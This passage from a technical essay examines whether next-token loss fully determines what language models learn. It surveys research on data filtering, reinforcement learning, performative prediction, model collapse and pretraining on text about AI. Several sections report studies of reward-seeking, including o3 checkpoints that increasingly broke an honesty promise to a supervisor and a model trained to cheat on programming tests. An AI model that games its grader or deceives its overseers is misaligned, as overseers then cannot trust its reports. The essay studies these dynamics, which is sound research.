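so this frequency is also the best prediction. If "I really like" continues with "it" in 80% of cases and "chocolate" in 20%, and "chocolate" has a multiplier of 4, the model will learn to give each of them 50%.

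If no multiplier is negative, weighted training is next-token prediction on a different mixture of text. People who think next-token prediction is the whole objective can point out that the model still only learns to predict. Their opponents can answer that this mixture may not exist anywhere in the world, and that explaining it requires knowing who or what set the multipliers.

### Removing tokens from the loss

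Developers usually filter whole documents, which gives every token in a rejected document a multiplier of 0. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, to test whether developers could keep a model from learning something dangerous without losing related useful knowledge. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

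A small classifier read each text in both directions and marked the medical tokens. It needed the context because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. The researchers then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights in two ways. In "loss masking", the model still read the medical tokens, but their loss had a multiplier of 0. In "removal", the researchers also replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

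The researchers measured the effect by calculating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the compute to match the model trained with token removal, and about one thirtieth to match the one trained with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. On two medical exams, the filtered models did little better than guessing. They lost a little accuracy in biology and none in more distant subjects.

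Under loss masking, the network may still learn to process medical words in order to predict the words around them, because gradients from later tokens that remain in the loss pass back through the computation at a masked token. Rathi and Radford raise a similar concern. They also tested how much fine-tuning on medical text an attacker would need to restore the missing ability. At the largest model size, undoing removal took roughly four times as many tokens as undoing loss masking. Learning from masked tokens would help explain the difference, but removal also hides the medical words from the model, which could produce the difference by itself.

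Nothing in the formula for the loss refers to medicine. The researchers' purpose affected the model only through the terms they deleted from the loss, and the effect was very large. Someone who counts the data as part of the narrow view can account for this result as they would for any choice of documents. But with loss masking, "the data" has to include a multiplier for each token's loss as well as the text, because the model is given all the text but trained to predict only part of it.

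### Learning the multipliers

Developers can train a program to rate texts instead of deciding by hand which ones matter. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) based the ratings on how much the texts help a model learn.

A single training step is enough to show the principle. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on text $i$. The step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\sum_i c_i g_i$. If $G$ is the gradient at $\theta'$ of the loss on held-out text, which the model doesn't train on, then raising the multiplier $c_i$ changes the held-out loss at the rate

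$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{held-out}}}{\partial c_i}=-\alpha\,g_i\cdot G.$$

A text should get a larger multiplier if its gradient points in the same direction as the held-out gradient. If the held-out gradient is (1, 0.5), a text with gradient (1, 1) has a dot product of 1.5 with it, and a text with gradient (1, −1) has a dot product of 0.5. Both texts help, but the first helps three times as much. In DataRater the multipliers in a batch add up to 1, so the first text's multiplier rises and the second's falls.

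Calian and colleagues calculated this effect through two successive training steps, after finding that more steps gave similar results. They used it to train a rating model with 50 million weights. The model scores whole passages, so every token in a passage gets the same multiplier. They then used the trained model to discard the lowest-rated passages. It gave low ratings to garbled characters, scanning errors and long tables of numbers, though nobody had specified these as signs of low quality.

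The benefit of filtering depended on the quality of the original text. The researchers discarded 75% of the passages from the Pile, a lightly filtered collection, but only 10% from C4, which its makers had already cleaned thoroughly. On the poorer collections, a model with a billion weights could match ordinary training with up to 46.6% less compute, including the compute used to rate the text. Training the rating model took additional compute equal to 58.4% of that needed to train one such model, so filtering saves compute overall only if developers reuse the ratings. On C4, some of the filtered runs never matched the unfiltered baseline.

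In ordinary training on shuffled text, any pressure towards updates that help with other texts is weak. DataRater measures how much training on a text helps with others, and selects for it. Its outer loop therefore optimises how well the model learns, which the loss on a single text doesn't measure. But in these experiments the outer loop's score was next-token loss on more text from the same collection, so both loops had the same final aim. The method would also work with another outer score, such as success at programming; the inner updates would still be token gradients, but the multipliers would favour text that improved programming.

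### From a reward to a multiplier

In reinforcement learning the model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a grader gives the answer a reward $R(y)$. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. Training tries to raise the average reward,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y).$$

The reward for a particular answer doesn't depend on the model's weights, but the answer's probability does. Because $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\ln p$, and because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens,

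$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big].$$

This is the policy gradient. It consists of the same token gradients as pretraining, each multiplied by the reward for the whole answer. Pretraining would have had a similar term if the model had written its own training text, but that text was fixed.

Programs usually subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. This doesn't change the average update if $b$ doesn't depend on the answer. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so the sum $\sum_y p_\theta\nabla\ln p_\theta=\nabla\sum_y p_\theta$ is zero, and multiplying it by $b$ still gives zero. The difference $R(y)-b$, called the advantage, is the multiplier for every token in the answer.

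Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 3 and the program draws two answers, "17 × 3 is 51" and "17 × 3 is 41". The first gets a reward of 1 and the second 0. With their average of 0.5 as the baseline, every token in the first answer has a multiplier of +0.5 and every token in the second −0.5. (Each answer affects its own baseline here, which halves the average update but leaves its direction the same.)

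The two answers begin with the same words, so the gradients for those words cancel. At the last token, the part of the gradient that lowers all the other scores cancels too. The update raises the score of "51" by 0.5 units, lowers the score of "41" by the same amount and leaves the other scores unchanged. If both answers had been right, or both wrong, every multiplier would have been zero. Reinforcement learning therefore can't improve a model on a problem that none of its sampled answers solves.

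Most answers share much less wording. If an answer contains nine correct steps and then a mistake, the tokens in the correct steps get the same negative multiplier as those in the mistake. This evens out over many samples, because correct steps also appear in successful answers. On average, a token's credit depends on how well the answers that continue from it turn out, compared with answers that use a different token at that point.

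Pretraining doesn't assign this credit. An opening phrase that makes the rest of a proof easier to write now becomes more probable for that reason, even if people rarely write it. The episode is now the whole answer instead of Patel's single token, so training takes account of a token's effects on the rest of the answer. It still doesn't reward an answer for its effects on the next prompt.

With negative multipliers, training is also no longer equivalent to predicting some other mixture of text. On fixed text, a negative multiplier would reward the model without limit for lowering a token's probability towards zero. In reinforcement learning, this effect weakens as an answer becomes improbable, because the model seldom writes it.

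### Training on successful samples

Some methods avoid negative multipliers by sampling many answers, discarding the failures and training on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. The multiplier is then 1 for the answers kept and 0 for those discarded, as in filtering. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) used a simple task to work out the effect of repeating this process in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*.

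The model reads a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to give their product. For the list 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, the answer is −1. A few training examples are long and show the running product after each number: 1, −1, 1, 1, −1. The others are short and give only the final answer. Each step in a long example is easy to learn, but finding the product of 50 numbers in one step is extremely hard. The model soon learns to write long answers correctly, but its short answers are still guesses.

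Suppose a share $p$ of the training examples is long. Because next-token training rewards accurate probabilities, the model also writes long answers with probability $p$, and it is right in $p+(1-p)/2$ of cases, or 62.5% when $p$ is 25%. But if the model always writes the most probable token, it does no better than guessing, because after the first number of an answer it gives stopping a probability of 60% and continuing 40%, so it stops. In the experiments, the model still failed in this way after nearly 13 million training sequences.

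Now sample answers from the model and keep those with correct working and a correct result. All the long answers survive, but only half of the short ones do. The share of long answers among the survivors is

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

Training on the survivors is ordinary next-token prediction on this new mixture. The odds of a long answer double each round, so the share of long answers rises from 25% to 40%, 57% and 73%. Once that share passes one third, continuing becomes more probable than stopping, and a model that always picks the most likely token gets everything right. Reaching this point takes one round from a starting share of 25% and six rounds from 1%.

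Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified model and found the same pattern in transformers, including with methods that use negative multipliers. With 50 numbers, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after very little reinforcement learning, and answers grew from one token to fifty. Switching to reinforcement learning too early in pretraining sometimes failed.

They also tried harder tasks. When only a quarter of the examples for multiplying five-digit numbers included the working, the model struggled with next-token training alone, but reinforcement learning then improved its accuracy rapidly. With seven-digit numbers and working in only a tenth of the examples, the model never learned the long method during pretraining, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify. They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included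 the reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained with reasoning in every example. Its accuracy then rose further, with answers that no longer resembled the training examples, which the doubling rule can't explain.

The growth in length is an example of a higher-order effect. The reward depended only on correctness, and the next-token loss alone would have kept the share of long answers at 25%. Length increased because long answers were more often right. This growth can be predicted from the reward and the model's starting habits together, but not from either alone.

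Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning (and can be improved)*, reach a related result for data that developers have selected once. Let $q$ be the distribution of answers before selection, and let $R$ be 1 for the answers they keep and 0 for the rest. For any positive number $u$, $u\ge 1+\ln u$. Setting $u=p_\theta(y)/q(y)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[R(y)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[R(y)\ln p_\theta(y)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

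Next-token training on the selected answers maximises the right-hand side, so it raises a lower bound on the average reward. The bound is exact when the model matches $q$ and becomes looser as the model moves away from it. Suppose 20% of the original answers were good and the model now produces good ones 80% of the time, with the relative frequencies within the good and bad groups unchanged. The average reward is 0.80, but the bound is only $0.2\,(1+\ln 4)$, or 0.48. Fine-tuning on hand-picked answers is therefore an approximate form of reinforcement learning, even if the developers think of it as imitation.

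### What spreads over a long run

The doubling rule applies to any habit that accompanies success. Suppose a habit appears in 10% of a model's answers, and answers with it succeed 90% of the time, compared with 50% for answers without it. After one round of training on the successes, the habit appears in 17% of answers, and after two rounds, in 26%. The habit doesn't have to cause the success, so a cheerful opening would spread just as fast if it happened to come before the better answers.

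Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for such pressures. It describes quantitatively why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and Apollo's researchers checked it on different models and training set-ups. *Physics of RL* presents the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader rewards and does that, which can succeed in many environments.

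Suppose developers spread 1,000 updates evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one of them gets 100 updates, while a strategy that works in all of them gets up to 1,000. With 500 environments, the trick gets only two. A general strategy can therefore start out much rarer than the trick and still overtake it. In the post's toy model, enough variety can likewise make up for a low initial probability of reward-seeking. But variety also favours ordinary general skills, such as arithmetic, that work in many environments.

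It is hard to tell whether real models seek reward, because a model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to help users behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these aims by changing what models believed about the grader.

In one experiment, two copies of a model were each trained on thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, using the ordinary next-token loss. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing a list in Python and users prefer another. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy writes lists the way the grader prefers in its documents, beliefs about the grader are controlling the behaviour.

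The documents had to describe the grader and someone else as having conflicting preferences. In early trials with only one preference, models inferred that other people probably shared it, so a model trying to please users would also have followed the grader's preference. The documents also never described how AI models behave, because such descriptions would have given the model something to imitate. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

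They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law, the results changed little over the run, so the later versions weren't just more suggestible.

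In another test, a model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by being dishonest. The table shows the share of cases where it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues prefer to compare log-odds, which don't flatten out near 0% and 100%. On that scale the gap between the columns grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on programming tests. Behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version.

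This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce a disposition that nobody put into the reward, but it comes from one o3 run, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer than before, perhaps because training on so much text about honesty made it more salient. The measure also counts any model that acts on its beliefs about the grader, whether approval is its final goal or a means to another. A model could score highly without having any goal beyond the current task, so the result doesn't establish the long-run aims that the strong claim asserts.

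*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) was a first attempt to repeat the finding on another model. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and the effect didn't appear. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that this kind of reinforcement learning won't always make a model seek reward.

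Even strong selection may not favour reward-seeking specifically. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motivations that would do equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Which one arises then depends on what the model was like beforehand and which motives are easiest to learn.

### Is the reward just a second objective?

A defender of the narrow view can accept all of this and reply that reinforcement learning has only added an objective. Developers chose the reward and stated it explicitly, and pretraining is as local as before. *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two objectives separately. Pretraining maximises the log-probability of texts from a fixed collection, while reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward for texts that the model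 writes. Since this difference is explicit, there seems to be no need for a hidden higher-order objective.

The reply is right about pretraining. The success of reinforcement learning is no reason to think that the next-token loss was rewarding good answers all along, and in the product task it clearly wasn't. But even according to the reply, next-token prediction is not the whole objective for models such as o3, which are the ones people use. The objective can also change while the loss function stays the same. Training on successful samples uses the next-token loss throughout, and a data filter can bring the developers' aims into pretraining before any reward exists.

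The two stages are also not independent, because the reward can only score what the model writes. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration therefore determines which motives the reward ever evaluates. Pretraining largely determines where that exploration starts.

An approach's starting probability also affects how quickly reinforcement learning can make it more likely. Suppose a model chooses between two approaches with rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, and gives the first a probability of $p$. The policy gradient on the difference between their scores is $p(1-p)(R_1-R_2)$. For the same difference in reward, this gradient is about 25 times smaller when the first approach starts at 1% than when it starts at 50%. Geodesic, a research group that studies how the model left by pretraining affects later reinforcement learning, calls such patterns "rich-get-richer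 dynamics". Repeated training on successful samples can avoid the slow start, because each full round doubled the odds of a long answer, however rare it was. This works only if the samples include some long answers.

Han and colleagues think pretraining can also trap a model in habits that reinforcement learning can't undo. They trained one program to play Go on a small board by imitating expert games and then using reinforcement learning, and another by reinforcement learning alone. The second did better, which they take as evidence that imitation had narrowed what the first explored during reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning from scratch isn't feasible in natural language, where a model has to choose among some 40,000 tokens at every step, and propose starting with artificial tasks that use a much smaller set of tokens.

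## When predictions change later training data

Pretraining on fixed text gives a model no reward for steering that text, because the text exists before the model predicts anything. Many other predictors affect what they predict, which can make their forecasts wrong or help them come true. When a traffic service forecasts a clear road, drivers switch to that road and congest it. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

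Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, review the theory of such predictors. Write $D(\theta)$ for the data that appear once people use a model with weights $\theta$, and $L(\theta,D)$ for the model's average loss on data $D$. If today's data come from a world that uses an older model with weights $\phi$, the new model's loss after its release is

$$L(\theta,D(\theta))=\underbrace{L(\theta,D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{L(\theta,D(\theta))-L(\theta,D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

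The learning term falls when the model predicts today's data better, and the steering term falls when the model's release makes later data easier for it to predict. A model can also change its data as a side effect, so a change in the data doesn't show that training favours models that cause it.

### Steering with an unchanged loss

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents small tests in which a learner can do better later by doing worse now. In the prediction test, the learner gets no input and guesses two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, at every step. Both have mean zero. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1, and the variance of $y_1$ is normally $\sigma^2$, but $y_1$ is exactly zero if the learner's last guess for $y_2$ was above 0.5. The loss is the squared error, so the best guess for the present step is zero for both numbers.

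If the learner guesses $g$ for $y_2$, its expected squared error on that number is $1+g^2$. A guess just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected error, compared with guessing zero. At the next step it removes the whole expected error on $y_1$, which is $\sigma^2$, so steering reduces the total whenever $\sigma^2$ is more than 0.25. With $\sigma^2=1$, a learner that always guesses zero has an expected error of 2 per step, while one that keeps its guess for $y_2$ just above 0.5 has an expected error of about 1.25.

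Ordinary gradient descent did not optimize for this gain. Each step's gradient pushes the guess for $y_2$ towards zero. The gain appears only at the next step, as a smaller error on $y_1$, and no gradient flows from that error back to the earlier guess.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the step size. The outer loop scored each learner by its ordinary loss on the last step of the interval. With large populations, the learners often ended up steering. Some learners guess above 0.5 for $y_2$ by chance, and they get copied because their loss is lower. Larger populations make such outliers more likely, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy them before gradient descent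 corrects them.

### Cooperating with a later self

The other test uses reinforcement learning. An agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues used a learning rule that counted only the current reward, and the agents learned to defect. When they added population-based training with a large population, many agents cooperated.

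This happened even when the outer loop compared agents after every single step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also favors cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step too, which raises its present reward. An agent that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 at every step after that, which is less than the cooperators around it earn.

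They tested the two explanations separately. To test the longer horizon, they used an outer loop that adjusted agents to increase their total reward over one or more steps. The agents learned to cooperate, but only when the total covered more than one step. To test the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which here keeps an average of the past rewards for each action. The agent chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher average.

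If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn an average of 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But the agent usually repeats its last action. While it cooperates, it mostly earns 0. An occasional defection earns 0.5, which can raise the average for defecting until the agent switches. Repeated defections then earn −0.5 each, which lowers that average until the agent returns to cooperating. In 10 of 30 runs, agents cooperated most of the time. This depended on a contrived start, in which the researchers gave the agent a false memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous action to cooperation. Without that start, every agent learned to defect.

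These tests show that an outer loop can produce behaviour that the inner loop's gradient works against, even with the same loss or reward at each step. A defender of the narrow view can reply that population-based training adds the objective of achieving low loss in a world the learner has already changed. That seems right, but then the loss formula alone doesn't determine what the whole process optimises. However, the agents in the dilemma had only one adjustable number, and the researchers deliberately made steering easy to discover.

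### The recommender and the limits of swapping

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicted which article a user would click and placed an article at the top of the page. Users became more interested in the topic of the top article. They also became more likely to return if they liked that article and less likely if they didn't.

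The audience changed even without an outer loop, because the researchers had built these effects into the simulation. With population-based training, which copied the most accurate of 20 learners every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

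The researchers compared learners at equal accuracy to check whether this was only a side effect of better predictions. Population-based training changed the audience more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below 60%. The general pattern also depended on the mix of users being fairly even at the start and changing faster than individual interests.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices accuracy to make the next step easier, another learner gets the benefit. Swapping brought steering close to its ordinary level in both small tests and prevented Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating. But agents in the dilemma still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten agents and selection at every step. In the recommender simulation,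 swapping hardly reduced the changes in the audience, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. The researchers think swapping is poorly suited to that setting because each copy of the site develops a different audience, which calls for different predictions.

### A language model that reads its own text

The earlier example of tokens A and B shows what would count as steering in a language model. Human text continues with A 60% of the time, and the token after A is easier to predict than the token after B. The table compares a model that gives A the true probability of 0.6 with one that gives it 0.9.

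| Probability given to A | Loss on text with 60% A | Steering term | Loss on the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.505 | 0 | 1.505 |
| 0.9 | 1.816 | −1.283 | 0.533 |

Training would favour the shift to 0.9 if it counted the loss in the last column, but ordinary retraining doesn't. Suppose the accurate model writes all the training data for the next model. Then A will appear in 60% of cases, so the next model minimizes its loss by giving A a probability of 0.6. A model that gave A a probability of 0.9 would write more predictable text, but only after its own training had ended. That text would lower its successor's loss, and no gradient from that loss would update the earlier model.

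If a model shifted to 0.9 for some other reason, retraining on its text would preserve the shift, because A would appear 90% of the time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model "stable" if it is the best predictor of the data it produces. In this example every probability of A is stable, but the loss on the model's own text is lowest, at zero, when A has a probability of 1. Retraining doesn't always converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a case where the data respond abruptly to the model, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

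Human text in the training data pulls later models back toward human frequencies. If the latest model writes a quarter of each new collection, and the rest is human text in which A always appears 60% of the time, then a model that gives A a probability of 90% is followed by one that gives it 67.5%, and the next gives it 61.9%.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. After correcting for the errors of AI detectors, they estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected. Some developers also train on model-written text deliberately,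 and *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic recipe.

Recent web datasets therefore depend on language models, but mostly on models earlier than the one being trained. Each pretraining run is still consequence-blind, meaning that it doesn't score predictions by their effects, even though one model's outputs can affect the data used to train later models.

### What selection among models would add

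Selection could reward steering if it compared models after each had changed its own data. Suppose a company gives one group of users the model that assigns A a probability of 0.6, and another group the steering model, which assigns it 0.9. The company then collects the text each model writes and keeps the model with the lower loss on its own text. It would keep the steering model, which has a loss of 0.533 against 1.505, even though that model's loss on human text is 0.311 higher.

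If the company pools the two collections in equal parts before scoring the models, A appears 75% of the time, and both models benefit equally from the easier text after it. The accurate model's loss is 1.132 and the steering model's is 1.175, so the accurate model wins. Pooling has the same effect here as context swapping, because competitors also get the benefits of steering.

The public web is a pool of this kind. If one company's model made web text more predictable, every other company that trained on the web would benefit too. A company that trains on its own users' conversations gets more of the benefit itself, so selection for steering is more plausible in that case. Even then, the company would have to choose between models by their loss on text the models had influenced, rather than on fixed human text.

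People can also select among a model's outputs, which doesn't require rival models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which users see several outputs, choose one and publish it. The next model trains on the published outputs to maximise their log-probability, as in ordinary pretraining. If users choose from many outputs, with rewards $r(x)$ describing their preferences, the probability of output $x$ changes to

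$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}[e^{r(y)}]}.$$

One round gives the same result as reinforcement learning with that reward and a penalty weight of 1 for moving away from the earlier model. After $t$ rounds, the equivalent penalty weight is $1/t$. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises towards its highest value among the first model's outputs, and that its variance falls to zero.

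Suppose users always choose between two texts and, when one begins with A and the other with B, pick the A text 75% of the time. The share of A rises from 60% to 72%, 82% and 89% over three rounds. The new text is easier to predict, but only because users preferred the more predictable option. If they had preferred B, the same loop would have made the text harder to predict. If half of each collection stays at the human frequencies, the share of A settles at about 70%. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar general result, that with reference data in every round, the model stays within a bounded distance of the original but still moves towards what users choose.

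Their theorems on selection assume a model that can represent any distribution, and their experiments used artificial data and small images. Users' preferences may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds this change to the loop, so that a model's outputs affect what people prefer and people's choices affect the next model.

Experiments on language models suggest that repeated imitation alone rarely strengthens a trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. In each cycle, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's output. When the models wrote free-form documents, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials. In the rest, it grew less, stayed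 about the same or faded.

The trait grew much more reliably when the researchers started each model from its predecessor's weights and trained it to prefer the predecessor's answers to the original model's. When they restarted from the original weights in each cycle, the growth mostly disappeared. Growth therefore seems to require both a consistent preference and weights that accumulate its effects. The researchers supplied that preference themselves, to represent users who favour recent models, so the experiment doesn't show that real users have it. They also used datasets far smaller than those used in pretraining.

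### Drift and model collapse

Training on model-written text can change the data even if nobody selects anything. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses simple models that predict each word from the few before it. In the simplest case, a model only counts how often each word occurs and then writes the next collection at those frequencies. A word with frequency $p$ will be missing from a batch of $M$ words with probability

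$$(1-p)^M.$$

A word that occurs once in a million words has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of a million. If it is absent and the batch completely replaces the old text, the word is permanently lost.

Such losses make the text less varied and, on average, easier to predict, but the expected frequency of every word stays the same from one generation to the next. Biologists call this drift when it happens to genes, and it could be mistaken for steering. In the A and B example, if each generation trains only on a limited sample of the last one's text, one of the two tokens will eventually disappear. A will survive 60% of the time and B 40%, matching their starting frequencies. A process that selected for predictable text would make A survive more often than that, because B has less predictable continuations.

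Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the resulting loss of variety and accuracy. Its severity depends on what else is in the training data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simple statistical model, that collapse is unavoidable if synthetic data completely replace real data in every generation, and argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Context Collapse* (2026) concludes that developers can avoid catastrophe by accumulating data carefully, but it also describes a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. These findings are compatible because real data may prevent collapse without restoring all the gains that more human text would have brought.

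*Position* (2026) argues that model collapse especially threatens communities whose languages have little text online, since generated text can more easily overwhelm a small collection.

Selection can counteract drift. Riis compares two rules for publishing text from models that look several words ahead. When the models published everything they wrote, the text gradually lost any structure that a model with a shorter memory couldn't reproduce. When publication rewarded quality, some of that structure survived, at 2.57 bits in an experiment with a five-symbol alphabet. In both cases, a later model trained with the next-token loss learns the frequencies of the published text. Predicting those frequencies requires knowing the publishing rule, as people who believe in longer loops would expect, but whoever publishes the text sets that rule.

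### Text about AI

Predictions about AI can also affect AI by becoming training text. If people write that AI systems will deceive their developers, and models learn from that text how AI systems behave, the prediction may help make itself true. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each.

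The researchers trained four models: one on ordinary text, one on text with most discussion of AI removed, and two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents written by other language models. For one of these last two models, the synthetic documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, behaving well. The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with a choice between a good and a bad action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

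| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of well-behaved AI helped more than removing discussion of AI, and the benefit extended to situations that the documents didn't cover. Examples of badly behaved AI did little harm, and only in situations that the documents covered. All four models then went through the same post-training, which didn't include reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Afterward, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary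 one, so bad examples in pretraining don't always do lasting harm.

The narrow view easily explains the main result, because a model that has learned to predict text about AI assistants answers as that text suggests an assistant would. Training did not reward the model for making the forecasts come true. A feedback loop could still form if people wrote about the model's behaviour and developers trained the next model on what they wrote. Tice and colleagues tested only one pass through this loop, from documents to behaviour. They also measured choices between two written options in a single exchange and trained each version only once, so the results provide little evidence about how a more capable model would act over a long task.

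## Experiments that could separate the two views

If next-token loss alone determined the result of pretraining, two models with the same loss on the same data should behave alike. But two models can make different errors and still have the same average loss, so matching the average isn't a fair test. This problem disappears at the lowest possible loss, where all models make the same predictions because each must give every token its true probability.

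### Equal loss, unequal models

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on artificial languages and got close to the lowest possible loss. They could calculate that minimum, 3.196, because they generated the sentences from a random grammar. The transformers learned to fill in a hidden token from the tokens on both sides, a task closely related to next-token prediction. The researchers then trained a linear readout to identify parts of each sentence's grammatical structure from the network's internal states.

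| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with an added, harmful target | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The harmful target made the network's internal states less useful for later tasks but barely changed the loss. The lookup table used the true probabilities as its internal states and was not a trained network. It had the lowest loss and the worst results on later tasks. In other experiments, accuracy kept rising after the loss had levelled off, and larger networks beat smaller ones with almost the same loss.

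Liu and colleagues explain these differences by flatness. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. A model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows why training might lead to flat minima. Suppose it predicts a number $y$ with the product $uv$, and $y$ varies across examples with an average of 1. With a loss of $\tfrac12(uv-y)^2$, the weights (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) make the same prediction and have the same average loss. The sharpness, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight, is $u^2+v^2$, or 4.25 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

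If the error on one example is $r=uv-y$, a step of size $\alpha$ changes $u$ by $-\alpha rv$ and $v$ by $-\alpha ru$. The difference between their squares then becomes

$$u'^2-v'^2=(u^2-v^2)(1-\alpha^2r^2).$$

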